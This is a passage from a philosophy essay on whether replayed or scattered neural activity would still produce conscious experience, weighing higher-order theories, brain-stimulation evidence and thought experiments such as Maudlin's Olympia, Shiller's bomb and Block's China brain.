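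However, the device also removes the thought's effects, whereas the evidence for empty states comes from cases where the effects remain. The dental patient complains, flinches and remembers the pain. The patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome describe what they see and conclude that something is wrong with their sight. In each case the supposed higher-order state has unusual causes but ordinary effects. Under full replay, the state has neither its ordinary causes nor its ordinary effects, and the effects may be part of what makes it a thought about seeing green.

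### Whether replayed firing still represents anything

Gidon and colleagues claim that replayed firing stays meaningful to the brain. Whether they are right depends on what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Philosophers have explained this in three main ways.

On one account, a state's content comes from its *present causal role*. A state counts as the thought "I am seeing green" because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, such as saying "green" when asked or inferring that I am not seeing red. With an overriding device, the firing in prefrontal cortex has no such tendencies. The word "green" would follow even if someone silenced that firing, and the firing would occur even if visual cortex were silent. On this account, the replayed firing has lost its content, and moving the neurons apart makes no further difference.

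Another answer is that content comes from history. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts evolved to pump it. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers explain mental content in a similar way. Roughly, a neural state represents green if evolution or learning shaped the brain to use it for dealing with green things. Replay doesn't change the neurons' history. The replayed firing is also a copy of earlier firing, much as a reprinted sentence is a copy that keeps the original's meaning. Gidon and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible on this account. A stricter historical theory could require that a state come from the mechanism whose job is to produce it, which would exclude states produced by a clamp. But it would probably also exclude many hallucinations, including the phosphenes that electrodes produce in blind people, which seem to represent light.

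Scattering is a problem for the historical account because a thought presumably depends on a pattern across a very large number of neurons, and evolution or learning gave that pattern its use. A single neuron in a dish can keep its function, just as a donated kidney in a cool box still has the function of filtering blood, but this doesn't show that the pattern survives scattering. If someone takes a clock apart and sends the pieces to different countries, each hand was still made to show the time, but it is doubtful that the clock still exists. A historical theory needs a further principle to determine whether the scattered neurons still form a thought.

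On the third account, a state represents whatever it reliably covaries with, as the number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age. The replayed firing doesn't covary with the color of the light, since it would be the same if the light were red. But suppose the device chose at random between recordings made under green light and recordings made under red. Firing in prefrontal cortex would then match firing in visual cortex every time. If correlation were enough, the higher-order state would still represent the sensation, although the sensation would no longer represent the light. However, covariation theories usually also require one thing to depend on the other by some law, and here the firing in each area depends on the recording, not on the firing in the other area.

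A covariation theorist could instead say that a state's content depends on what it covaries with in normal conditions. If the device were turned off, the neurons in an intact brain would respond to green light again, so their firing might keep its content during the replay. Scattered neurons would still not respond to light, so their firing could keep its content only if normal conditions include being in someone's head. In that case the theorist is relying on what used to be normal for those neurons, which brings the account close to the historical one.

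| Source of content | Replay in place | Scattered replay |
|---|---|---|
| Present causal role | Lost | Lost |
| Covariation during the replay | Lost | Lost |
| Covariation in normal conditions | Kept | Lost, unless being in the brain counts as normal |
| Evolutionary or learning history | Kept | Kept by single neurons, doubtful for patterns across many |

### What each version implies

If the replayed firing in prefrontal cortex has lost its content, there is no higher-order state, and every version of the theory that requires an actual higher-order state implies that the participant experiences nothing. If the content survives, the implications of these versions differ.

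Rosenthal's theory, combined with historical content, gives critics of functionalism the result they want:

1. Having an actual higher-order thought that one is sensing green is enough for an experience of green.
2. Whether some firing is such a thought depends on its pattern and on the history of the neurons.
3. Replay in place reproduces the pattern in neurons with the right history.
4. So the participant has an experience of green.

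No premise requires the neurons to influence one another. Gidon and colleagues claim only that nothing in higher-order theories would prohibit the experience, whereas here the theory implies it. Some functionalists do understand functional roles in terms of what a state evolved or learned to do, so the combination isn't contrived. Brown's version has the same implication, except that the experience belongs to the higher-order state. On both versions, the device wouldn't need to replay activity in the visual cortex.

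Rosenthal could reject the second premise. On his theory, the higher-order state must be an assertion, and asserting something seems to differ from merely entertaining it in what the state does. Someone who asserts that she sees green is ready to say so and to act on it, but the replayed participant isn't ready to do anything. However, a theorist who explains content by history might explain assertion by history too, and the argument would then succeed.

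Perceptual reality monitoring is harder to classify. If experience requires a mechanism that checks whether sensory activity is reliable, there is no experience during replay, because the device would produce the verdict "reliable" whatever the visual cortex was doing. If the verdict is enough however it arises, something still has to connect it to the sensation of green. A pointer that works through a live connection would point to nothing during an overriding replay. On the joint view that Lau and Brown describe, the participant would then seem to see a color vividly, but no particular color. They suggest that peripheral vision is often like this.

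On Carruthers's version, a sensation must have the right content and also be able to cause a higher-order thought, but the clamps prevent it from causing anything. Carruthers also holds that what a sensation represents depends partly on which systems can use it, so he would have little reason to grant that the content survives. A critic might object that the sensation may still be disposed to cause a thought even though the clamps block it, just as a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile even though the foam keeps it from breaking. This objection has some force for replay in place, where the synapses work and the clamps could be removed at any moment, but none for scattered replay, where there is no path between the neurons and therefore no disposition to block.

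The table gives the verdicts for an overriding device.

| Version | Content depends on present causal role | Content depends on history, replay in place | Content depends on history, scattered replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal's actual thoughts | No experience | Experience of green, unless asserting requires a present role | The same, if the neurons still form a thought |
| Brown, Lau and LeDoux's higher-order representations | No experience | Experience of green | The same, if the neurons still form a representation |
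| Lau's perceptual reality monitoring | No experience | Green, an unspecific sense of seeing, or nothing | At most an unspecific sense of seeing, if pointing needs a connection |
| Carruthers's dispositions | No experience | No experience, unless an obstructed disposition counts | No experience |

### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Many higher-order theorists locate higher-order states at least partly in the prefrontal cortex, so artificially producing activity there might be informative. Surgeons do this by passing current between electrodes in the brains of awake patients, usually to find the source of their epilepsy, and asking whether they notice anything. Raccah, Block and Fox (2021) review decades of such work in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* and argue that it counts against higher-order and workspace theories.

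In a study of 67 patients and 1,537 electrode sites across the cortex, stimulation produced an effect that patients noticed at about 67 percent of sites in regions such as primary visual cortex. Rates were lowest at the front of the prefrontal cortex, and at the frontal pole patients never noticed anything. Rosenthal and Lau had proposed in 2011 that part of this region, together with the upper side of the frontal lobe, makes visual information conscious.

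Stimulation does have effects further back and lower down. In a study of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, 22 patients reported smells, tastes, bodily sensations and emotions. They never reported a change in what they saw, and stimulating 83 percent of the 172 sites had no effect. When surgeons stimulated part of the cingulate cortex in two other patients, both felt they were facing some challenge and were determined to get through it, a feeling one of them compared to driving into a storm.

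Stimulating the prefrontal cortex almost never changes what a patient is already perceiving. Raccah and colleagues think that every version of higher-order theory should predict such changes. If the prefrontal cortex duplicates the content of perception, disturbing it while a patient looks at her doctor should distort the doctor's face. If it contains pointers to sensory activity, disturbing them should make her conscious of different sensory activity or disrupt the monitoring. They found one possible case in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a patient who said the doctor's face kept turning into other faces, but he had already hallucinated faces while looking at the doctor's coat. Stimulating the fusiform gyrus, a visual area outside the prefrontal cortex, commonly distorts the faces that patients are looking at.

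This is a problem for higher-order theories, particularly those with full-content states, but it falls far short of refuting them. Nobody knows whether the current excites neurons, inhibits them or does both. Prefrontal neurons seem to encode information in patterns spread over large circuits, which a local current might not meaningfully change. Patients might also miss subtle changes. Raccah and colleagues mention these limits, and note that damage to the side of the prefrontal cortex, or magnetic stimulation of it, impairs perception in controlled tasks. They still expect that a disturbance as crude as an electric current would affect ongoing perception in some way if the theories were right.

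Later recordings have not settled the matter. *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (Block, 2024) reviews studies in which researchers used electrodes inside the skull to work out from prefrontal activity what people were perceiving. They could recover only high-level features, and only briefly, even when the person kept perceiving the same thing. Researchers have taken these results both to support prefrontal theories and to challenge them. The results seem easier to reconcile with lean higher-order states than with states that must represent every visible detail for as long as someone sees it.

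The stimulation studies have a more basic limitation as evidence about replay, because running current through a patch of cortex doesn't reproduce the firing that occurs when someone thinks she is seeing green. If the patient notices nothing, the current may never have produced a higher-order state. If she does notice something, the experience may depend on the effects of the forced activity elsewhere in her brain, which was free to respond.

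A replay confined to her prefrontal cortex would be a better test of empty higher-order states. Suppose she sat in the dark while a device made her prefrontal neurons fire exactly as they had when she once saw green, and her other neurons responded freely. Rosenthal and Brown should expect her to see green. On the joint view, she should have the sense of seeing a color, but no particular color. Carruthers should expect no visual experience unless the prefrontal activity produces a sensation in her visual cortex, since otherwise there is no sensation to become conscious. Even if she said she saw green, someone who thinks experience depends on first-order states could answer that the device had only made her believe she did.

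## Whether capacities that are never used can matter to experience

A functionalist who denies that a replayed brain has experience can point out that it would have gone through the same sequence even if the light had been red instead of green. But it seems odd that what someone experiences now should depend on how her brain would have responded to a red light that nobody switched on.

Campero and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between computation and consciousness. Whether a system performs a computation depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, but whether it is conscious presumably depends only on what it is actually doing. They borrow an example from the philosopher Colin Klein. Anaesthetics presumably work by preventing activity that would otherwise occur, so a drug that acted only on neurons that weren't going to fire shouldn't make anyone unconscious.

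Two different programs can also make a computer do exactly the same thing on a given run. In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2018) compares a program that applies OR to two registers with one that applies AND. If both registers contain "true", both programs produce "true" and leave the machine in the same state. If only one of them gave rise to an experience, that would be due entirely to what the programs would have done with other register values.

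### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) turned this worry into an argument that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. The argument involves two machines, Klara and Olympia, that store information in troughs of water, with a full trough standing for 1 and an empty one for 0. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* describes the moving part as a hose that can fill an empty trough, empty a full one by knocking out its stopper, or leave a shielded one alone. Such a machine could carry out any computation, though very slowly. So if running some program is enough for an experience of green, Klara can have that experience by running it.

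Olympia goes through the same states as Klara but follows a recording. *Re: Implementation*, a post from an online discussion of Maudlin's paper, shows how to build a very small Olympia. Suppose Klara has two troughs, the left one empty and the right one full. On one run, Klara moves right, empties the right trough, moves back and fills the left one. Its action at each step depends on its internal state and on whether the trough it has reached is full.

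Olympia has five troughs in a row, one for each moment of that run. Pipes join the first, fourth and fifth, which stand for Klara's left trough, and another pipe joins the second and third, which stand for her right one. The first group starts empty and the second starts full. An arm travels along the row, emptying the third trough and filling the fifth. Because of the pipes, the water level in each group changes as it did in Klara's corresponding trough. But the arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

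Olympia therefore can't respond correctly to any other input. Maudlin fixes this by attaching to each step a copy of Klara, set to the corresponding point in the calculation. If a trough differs from the recording, the attached copy takes over and finishes the calculation. The copies do nothing as long as the input is the recorded one.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Running a certain program on a certain input is enough for an experience of green.
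2. A machine runs the program if and only if it goes through the right states and would also have gone through the right states given other inputs.
3. If two machines undergo the same physical activity during some period, they have the same experiences during that period.
4. With the copies attached, Olympia would have responded correctly to other inputs. So it runs the program and has the experience.
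5. Without the copies, Olympia undergoes the same activity, so it has the experience too.
6. But without the copies, Olympia isn't running the program.

Chalmers calls a thesis like the first premise "computational sufficiency" in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. The premise says only that running the program is enough for the experience, not that it is necessary, so steps 4 to 6 don't strictly contradict it. But if a machine that merely follows a recording also has the experience, running the program no longer explains it. The functionalist would also lose the main reason for denying that a replayed brain has experience. As Standish points out, the argument is persuasive only if we assume that Olympia without the copies is too simple to be conscious.

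*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* describes a variant in which some of the idle copies have rusty parts and would break down if they ever had to run. If a conscious machine must be able to respond correctly to *every* valid input, the rust would determine whether Olympia was conscious, even though no rusty part ever moves. But that standard is too strict for people, since someone with brain damage who can't recognize faces can still see green.

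In another post from the same discussion, a contributor imagines someone listening to music with her eyes closed, whose visual capacities are altered so that she would lose consciousness if she opened them. While her eyes stay closed, her neural activity is unchanged, and she plausibly goes on hearing the music. A functionalist can agree, because the capacity to respond to light isn't part of the role of hearing music. Gidon and colleagues draw a similar distinction between core computations, which affect experience, and auxiliary ones, which don't, much as a car needs its engine to move but not its window motor. This distinction helps functionalists explain the music listener and perhaps some of the rust, but not Olympia, because the idle copies provide all of its alternatives, including those that belong to the role of seeing green.

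Bruno Marchal came up with a similar argument independently in 1988, according to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*. In Standish's retelling, artificial neurons in a glass plate signal to one another with light while a camera films them. Marchal then cuts the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that the light excites each neuron exactly as before. The plate no longer contributes anything, so he removes it, and then switches off the lamp for the same reason. This leaves a film running through a projector. Since motion is relative, the film could instead stand still while an observer moved past it, so whether an experience occurred would depend on the observer's movement. Projecting the film onto disconnected neurons is already a form of replay, so a functionalist who denies experience under replay can reject the argument at that step.

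### A clamp that never has to act

Maudlin uses idle machinery to give a system alternatives, whereas Gidon and colleagues' 2025 simulation uses an idle device to remove them. Its five model neurons, *a* to *e*, form a ring in which each receives signals from the three before it. Of the two input nodes, one drives *a* and the other drives *b*. If only one node is active, the neuron it drives fires but can't set off the others. Green light activates both nodes, which makes all five neurons fire. The network stands in for whatever computation the reader thinks is enough for experience, and Gidon and colleagues don't claim that five neurons can see green.

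They then held each neuron to its recorded response to green light, using the kind of clamp that injects current only when the neuron's voltage departs from the recording.

| Clamp | Light | Current from the clamp | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Green | None ("nothing type I") | All five |
| On | Green | None ("nothing type II") | All five |
| Off | Red | None | *b* only |
| On | Red | Replaces the missing input to *a* | All five |

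Under green light, the neurons make one another fire just as they did during the recording, so the clamp has nothing to correct, and switching it on or off doesn't change their activity. But with the clamp on, they would also have fired this way under red or any other light. Gidon and colleagues call the device a *counterfactual eraser* because it removes the network's capacity to fire differently and, in this case, changes nothing else.

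They conclude that functionalism leads to a paradox. If experience depends on the computation, and the computation requires that other activity was possible, then switching on the clamp changes or even abolishes the experience, although the clamp does nothing to the brain.

This assumes that the clamp is part of the system that does the computing. Gidon and colleagues defend the assumption with a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a rule. Their replay device checks each operation against a recording. The device only monitors while the machine's own rule produces every step, as it does if nobody has changed the tape, but it overrides the machine if someone has. They therefore count the device as part of the machine's rule, and this enlarged rule allows only one sequence.

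That is true of the machine and the device together, but the machine by itself still has its old rule. The same holds for the network and the clamp. To get the paradox, Gidon and colleagues need a reason to assess the network together with the clamp. They don't treat every restriction this way. They say that glasses that turned every light green would not change the computation, even though the wearer would never respond to red either. The glasses change the network's input, whereas the clamp changes how the network would respond to a given input.

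In living tissue, a correcting clamp would hardly ever be idle, because neurons are noisy and no two runs are exactly alike. Gidon and colleagues say that the clamp would have to replace the noise in the present run with the recorded noise. It would therefore stay idle only if the brain's noise happened to match the recording, but the argument requires only that such a match be possible.

Gidon and colleagues compare the clamp with a device in a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones plans to commit an immoral act, and someone secretly implants a monitor in his brain that will make him do it if he changes his mind. Jones goes through with the act on his own, and the monitor never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Gidon and colleagues then replace the monitor with a counterfactual eraser and ask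 whether a functionalist can still hold Jones responsible, since on the functionalist's view he may have lost consciousness. But if we judge Jones's responsibility by what actually led him to act, we could use the same test to decide whether he was conscious.

### The bystander and the bomb

Derek Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists" presents a similar problem without a recording. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, functionalists need to explain why influences that disrupt a system's patterns of behaviour and state change don't remove its consciousness. A blog post, *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, describes his main case. An ordinary person stands next to a bomb so sensitive that it is likely to explode at every millisecond, vaporising her brain. It never explodes, but only by luck, because tiny vibrations in the air determine whether it goes off and nothing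 she does makes a difference.

If a woman sat near a bomb that was likely to explode and vaporise her brain at every moment but never did, it seems she would be conscious the whole time. But if consciousness depends on the probabilities of transitions between brain states, the bomb should make her unconscious even though it never explodes.

Shiller considers several ways to exclude the bomb and finds problems with each. Functionalists could ignore all external forces, but brains depend on some, such as pressure. They could ignore only *abnormal* forces, but what is normal may depend on other people or on evolutionary history, so whether an atom-for-atom duplicate of you was conscious could depend on distant events. Ignoring only *destructive* forces wouldn't help if we replaced the bomb with a magnetic device that was likely to disrupt her visual cortex but happened to stay off.

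Functionalists could instead keep the actual forces on her brain fixed when they consider what it would have done. The bomb exerted no force, so it would not affect the result. Shiller objects that this proposal would wrongly exclude systems that work only because the forces on them change. Finally, functionalists could say that the bomb leaves the brain's dispositions in place and would only stop them from showing. Shiller doubts that there is always a fact about whether something has removed a disposition or only blocked it.

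The clamp would have intervened *because* the light was red, whereas the bomb doesn't respond to anything the bystander's brain does. A functionalist who requires alternatives can therefore assume that the bomb doesn't explode, in which case the bystander's brain would have responded normally to a red light, and conclude that she is conscious. We can't assume that the clamp would have stayed idle under a red light, because it is designed to respond to such changes.

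In a second version, the bombs are inside the victim's synapses, so functionalists who ignore the first bomb only because it is outside the brain can't ignore these for the same reason. The blog post's author finds some support for the intuition that the victim stays conscious, but gives it less weight because the disruption is so unfamiliar. The bystander's case is more familiar, since people stay conscious while driving, playing sport or fighting, when their surroundings constantly change what their brains are likely to do next. However, this evidence rests on memories and reports, which would be the same whether or not such changes affected experience.

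### Fading experience and deleted branches

Chalmers supports functionalism with a thought experiment called the *fading qualia* argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. In it, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal in the same way. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) quotes a definition from Chalmers on which the replacement must preserve the pattern of causal dependence between the components.

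Chalmers argues that the final silicon brain probably has the same experience as the original. If it had none, the experience must have disappeared during the replacement. It would be strange for one chip to make it vanish all at once. If it faded gradually, then halfway through, the person would have only a dull experience of red, but she would sincerely say that it was bright red, and her thinking would work perfectly well. Chalmers finds it implausible that such a person could be so wrong about her own experience.

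In the *dancing qualia* version, surgeons install a silicon copy of her visual system and a switch that connects either the copy or the original to the rest of her brain. If the silicon produced blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would make her experience alternate between red and blue. She would not notice, because everything she is disposed to think and say would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe.

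Bishop uses this form of argument against the counterfactual condition. He begins with Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions unless someone applies a brake. If we know that the brake will stay off, the wheel's course is fixed, and a simpler machine with no brake could go through the same positions. Bishop applies this to a robot, R₁, that is conscious because it has the same detailed functional organization as a conscious system. R₁ looks at a red square that never moves and repeatedly reports the colour. Bishop deletes the branches that its program doesn't take, one at a time, until he reaches R₂, a robot whose program allows only the sequence that R₁ followed.

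If R₁ has a bright experience of red and R₂ has none, the experience must change at some robot in between. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking a branch that neither uses. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting such a branch could affect the experience, so he concludes that R₂ has the same experience as R₁.

Chalmers replied that R₂, unlike R₁, isn't sensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by imagining that the link between R₁'s camera and its image memory breaks, leaving the memory stuck on the red square. R₁ would now report red whatever was in front of it, but its program would receive the same numbers as before, so its experience shouldn't change. This shows that sensitivity to the outside world isn't necessary for experience. Functionalists can accept that because, as with the green glasses, R₁'s program, unlike R₂'s, could still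 respond to different numbers in the image memory.

Bishop's argument is also weaker than Chalmers's, which it copies. In Chalmers's case, the person keeps every capacity to notice, compare and reason, so if her experience faded, she would be badly mistaken about it. Bishop's deletions remove those capacities bit by bit. By the end, R₂ prints "red" but couldn't report that the square had become duller, and a functionalist can deny that it believes anything about its experience. The experience could fade along with the beliefs, without any one deletion making a large difference. Bishop's argument then rests only on the intuition that an unused branch can't matter now, which is also Maudlin's third premise.

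The blog post on Shiller mentions that fading and dancing qualia arguments might support the view that the bystander is conscious. The dancing qualia argument seems particularly strong against the idle clamp. Suppose someone looks at a green light while an experimenter switches the clamp on and off every few seconds, and her brain happens to follow the recording exactly. If the clamp abolishes her experience, then her experience comes and goes. But whenever the clamp is off, she has all her ordinary capacities, and she remembers seeing the green light without a break. Unlike R₂, she has beliefs about her experience, and they would be false if her experience had been interrupted. Functionalists who accept Chalmers's argument have good reason to avoid this result.

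### Replies to Maudlin

Barnes replies to Maudlin in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that a computation's input must be an active cause of what the machine does. Olympia fails this condition because the arm's movements come from the recording and not from the water in the troughs. Barnes concludes that Olympia isn't running the program, with or without idle copies of Klara attached, and that Maudlin's second premise is therefore false. On this view, a machine can go through the right states, and be ready to respond correctly to other inputs, without running the program.

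The network under an idle clamp passes this test. Green light activates the input nodes, which make *a* and *b* fire, and these set off the others. Passing doesn't prove that the network is performing the computation, because the test is only a necessary condition. But if only the actual causes matter, the network is performing it. Barnes's reply to Maudlin then gives functionalists a reason to ignore the clamp as well.

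Hardcastle also thinks a computational theory can survive, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the computations actually carried out. A computation is one particular run of an algorithm, which covers many possible inputs. If experience depends on the run, the machine may not need to be able to do everything the algorithm describes.

Klein (2008) calls the difficulty the Superfluous Structure Problem and answers it with a theory of dispositions. On his view, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs without being able to handle all of them. The rusty copies don't matter, because they don't take part in the run. Olympia's arm has no disposition to respond to a full trough, so Olympia presumably isn't running Klara's program.

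Neurons under an idle clamp keep their intrinsic dispositions. Each would still respond to a change in its neighbours if the clamp let it, and these dispositions produce all the firing on the actual run. So on Klein's view too, the idle clamp shouldn't matter to experience. The view has more trouble with devices that are part of the neurons. If engineers built the clamp into the cell membrane, it would no longer be obvious that the neuron has one disposition and the clamp another. Shiller's bombs in the synapses raise the same difficulty.

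Standish reports Klein's later objection that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine, a computer that can look up answers it didn't compute. Olympia looks up the results of Klara's run, so Klein doubts that this is the sort of computation consciousness would depend on. The objection applies to a replayed brain that follows a recording, but not to the network under an idle clamp, because the clamp compares the neurons' activity with stored answers that the neurons don't use.

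Kanai and Ma, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, keep the requirement that a system have alternatives, but add that the parts responsible for them must be active during the actual run. In their two-variable machine, the component that stores *y* is used at every step, and changing its value would have led to a different sequence. Removing Olympia's copies would not change the run, so Kanai and Ma don't count them as part of the organization that matters to experience.

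The idle clamp is a harder case for them because it prevents alternatives rather than providing them. Every neuron is active in the run, so the network meets the added condition. But with the clamp on, changing one neuron has no lasting effect on the others, because the clamp restores the recorded activity, and so the network fails their main requirement. However, removing the clamp leaves the run unchanged, just as removing Olympia's copies does. By their test for the copies, we should then assess the network without the clamp, which restores the alternatives.

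### Whether idle Klaras and an idle clamp go together

A functionalist could consistently hold that the clamp matters to experience and the copies of Klara do not. She could say that experience requires alternatives, and that active parts must provide them. The network under the clamp would fail because it has no alternatives, and Olympia with the copies would fail because the parts that provide its alternatives are inactive.

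But this would be hard to justify. The usual reason for ignoring the copies is that machinery contributing nothing to the present run can't affect present experience, and that reason applies equally to the clamp. If an idle clamp can abolish an experience, it isn't clear why idle copies can't provide one. She would need an objection that doesn't depend on the copies being idle. She might reasonably argue, for instance, that a row of separate machines waiting to take over doesn't form a single system with Olympia.

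If she ignores both, the paradox that Gidon and colleagues describe disappears, because the participant sees green whether the clamp is off or idle. Experience would then depend on which parts actually cause which changes, which the blog post on Shiller calls "manifest" causal relations. The post suggests that these relations also solve the problem of the rock and the wall. A wall and a laptop running Word differ greatly in what causes what inside them, even if we ignore what they would have done in other circumstances.

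One might object that causation itself depends on what would have happened otherwise. On a simple counterfactual account, *a* and *b* helped to make *c* fire only if *c* wouldn't have fired without them, and with the clamp on, *c* would have fired anyway. Gidon and colleagues avoid this by adopting a mechanistic view of causation, on which the signals from *a* and *b* count because they actually bring about the firing. The simple account also has a well-known problem with backups, such as the idle clamp. If one gunman shoots someone while a second stands ready in case the first misses, the first still causes the death, even though the victim would have died anyway.

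Functionalists who accept this may have to give up computational functionalism. A program normally covers many inputs, so running it seems to involve being able to respond to inputs that never arrive. The blog post therefore presents the bomb case as evidence against computational functionalism, but not against functionalism in general. Klein would disagree, because his view allows a system to run a program on only some of its inputs.

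### Accepting that unused capacities matter

The other option is to reject Maudlin's third premise. Experience might depend on a system's present properties as well as its activity, and its capacities are among those properties. A bridge that can carry forty tonnes differs from one that can carry ten, even when both are empty. Inactive parts can also carry information. Campero and colleagues mention that a zero in an artificial network's list of values and a neuron that doesn't fire can both be informative.

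Integrated information theory implies that capacities that are never used can matter to experience. Gidon and colleagues expect φ to fall dramatically even if the clamp never injects current, because the clamp allows only one course of events. They treat the clamp as a condition acting on the neurons rather than as part of the network, partly because it works on a much faster timescale. They don't think the fall in φ is a formal problem for the theory, because the theory is about what a system is and not, like functionalism, about what it does.

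Functionalists could say something similar, since Lewis's definition of pain already mentions tendencies as well as actual causes. But the comparison with the bridge supports this only for capacities that depend on how the system itself is built. An idle clamp changes nothing in the neurons, so anyone who thinks it alters experience must hold that a device outside the network can change experience without exerting any force on the network. Integrated information theorists may be willing to accept this. If functionalists accept it, they again face the problem that the bystander might lose consciousness because of a bomb that never goes off, and every idle copy of Klara becomes potentially relevant.

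Standish considers the reply that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, every alternative happens in some universe, so Olympia's copies do run somewhere. But this does not explain why the experience in this universe should depend on what they do in another.

### When the clamp does the work

We can ignore an idle clamp without ignoring one that makes neurons fire. In ordinary replay, the device contributes to the actual run, to a degree that depends on the case. The table shows what follows if only actual causes matter.

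| Case | What the clamp supplies | Do the neurons make one another fire? | Does the original computation take place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting clamp, green light | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting clamp, no light | Missing signals from the eyes | Yes | Yes, with artificial input |
| Correcting clamp, blocked synapses | All the firing | No | No |
| Overriding clamp | All the firing | No | No |
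| Scattered replay | All the firing | No | No |

When Gidon and colleagues replayed the recording without light, the clamp supplied exactly the current that the nodes would have supplied. It was in effect an artificial eye, and the five neurons processed its signals as usual. A functionalist who thinks idle devices make no difference to experience should treat this like the electrical stimulation that makes blind people see spots of light, and accept that a brain in this state would see green.

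This changes one of the conclusions about global workspace theory. If availability means that other processes *could* use a content for a new task, a participant under a correcting clamp does not experience green, because the clamp would stop her from using "green" to answer an unexpected question. But if nobody asks a question, the clamps on her language and memory systems may never correct anything. A workspace theorist who ignores idle clamps should then say that green is available to those systems and that she experiences it.

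In a real brain, the clamp would have to correct for noise throughout the brain. A neuron's neighbours might still cause most of its firing, with the clamp making only small corrections, or the clamp might cause nearly all of it. Functionalists who rely on actual causes have no obvious place to draw a line between these cases, and may have to accept that experience under replay can be partial or indeterminate.

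There is no such uncertainty when an overriding device determines every spike. The argument from idle machinery then gives no reason to think that the participant has an experience, because the device isn't idle and the neurons no longer make one another fire. With a correcting clamp, whether the neurons or the device cause the firing also gives functionalists a reason to accept experience at the first step of the replay experiment and deny it at the second. Before the light closes the synapses, signals between the neurons cause most of the firing. Afterwards the clamp causes all of it, even though every neuron fires exactly as before.

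## Scattered parts that still affect one another

Functionalists can argue that a replayed brain has no experience because its neurons no longer make one another fire. They can't give this reason when the neurons are scattered but still interact. In that case, radio links carry every signal between the participant's distant neurons and connect them to her eyes and muscles. If someone changes the light she is looking at from green to red, she says "red".

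If the toy system's workspace were in Lima, its report part in Oslo, its memory in Nairobi and its planning in Hanoi, all 32 transitions would still hold, and holding the workspace at red under a green light would still turn the other three parts red. Chalmers requires the parts of an implementation to occupy distinct regions, but he puts no limit on the distance between them. Kanai and Ma conclude in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify a relevant structure that the simulation lacks. The same requirement applies to anyone who denies consciousness to the scattered neurons.

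A theory on which a certain organization is enough for experience in any system therefore seems to imply experience in a scattered system with that organization. Chalmers's gradual-replacement argument also supports this conclusion if we replace connections instead of cells. Replacing one axon with a radio link that has the same delay changes nothing the participant does or says, and neither does replacing the next one.

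### The nation of China

The best-known system of this kind has people in place of neurons. *The China Brain*, an extract from Block's paper "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), starts with a robot that looks human but has a team of little men in its hollow head. Its sense organs switch on lights, buttons move its muscles, and a card on the wall shows the state of the whole system. Each man follows one rule. For example, one man waits until the card reads "G" and input light 17 comes on, then presses output button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together the men carry out a machine table, which lists a person's next output and next state for every combination of state and input.

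Block then imagines the billion people of China doing the job for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio, satellites display the current state in letters that everyone can see, and the nation controls an artificial body. The nation would be functionally equivalent to you, so functionalism implies that it would have your mental states, including your experiences. Block thinks there is at least an initial reason to doubt that the nation would experience anything. If it wouldn't, functional equivalence isn't enough for experience. He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument.

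Block grants the obvious objection that a brain seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men, but he points to two differences. We know from our own case that brains can have experiences, and we can explain the robot's screams without supposing it feels pain, because its designers built it to mimic us. He concludes that functionalists need to give us a reason to believe their view, since it has an absurd consequence that we have no independent reason to believe.

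Both differences make experience more plausible in the scattered neurons than in Block's nation. The neurons are the participant's own, they supported her experiences before anyone moved them, and nobody designed them to imitate a person. Block also sees nothing absurd in someone whose brain controls his body by radio. He imagines a business that removes brains for cleaning, at first stretching the nerves like rubber bands and later replacing them with radio links so that customers can move around. His nation seems absurd mainly because its parts are people, so our reaction to it is weak evidence about whether distance between parts matters.

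Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Block that a billion people would be too few to run the system. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they argued that it would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million homunculi. Such a number could come from the eye alone, which has about 100 million light receptors. Even if each receptor could only be on or off, together they could form 2 to the power of 100 million patterns, or about 10 to the power of 30 million, and a machine table needs entries for every pattern. Nobody can picture that many people, so intuitions about a billion people may be weak evidence.

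This reply works only against a nation that follows a machine table, as Block's does. If each person imitates one neuron instead, 86 billion people are enough. Block's version is also organized differently from a brain. A single displayed letter is the state of the entire system, and at each step one citizen acts while the rest wait. No part of the nation stores a memory that another part could use. Chalmers requires that states have separate parts. By that standard, Block's nation is more like a lookup table than a brain, and a functionalist can deny that it has experience. But the requirement doesn't exclude a nation whose citizens imitate neurons. A functionalist who thinks a brain's organization is enough for experience must either accept that this nation has experience or find something else that it lacks.

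### The United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) makes a similar argument about a real nation. Materialism here is the view that people have experiences because of how their matter is organized. Schwitzgebel begins with two imaginary species before turning to the United States.

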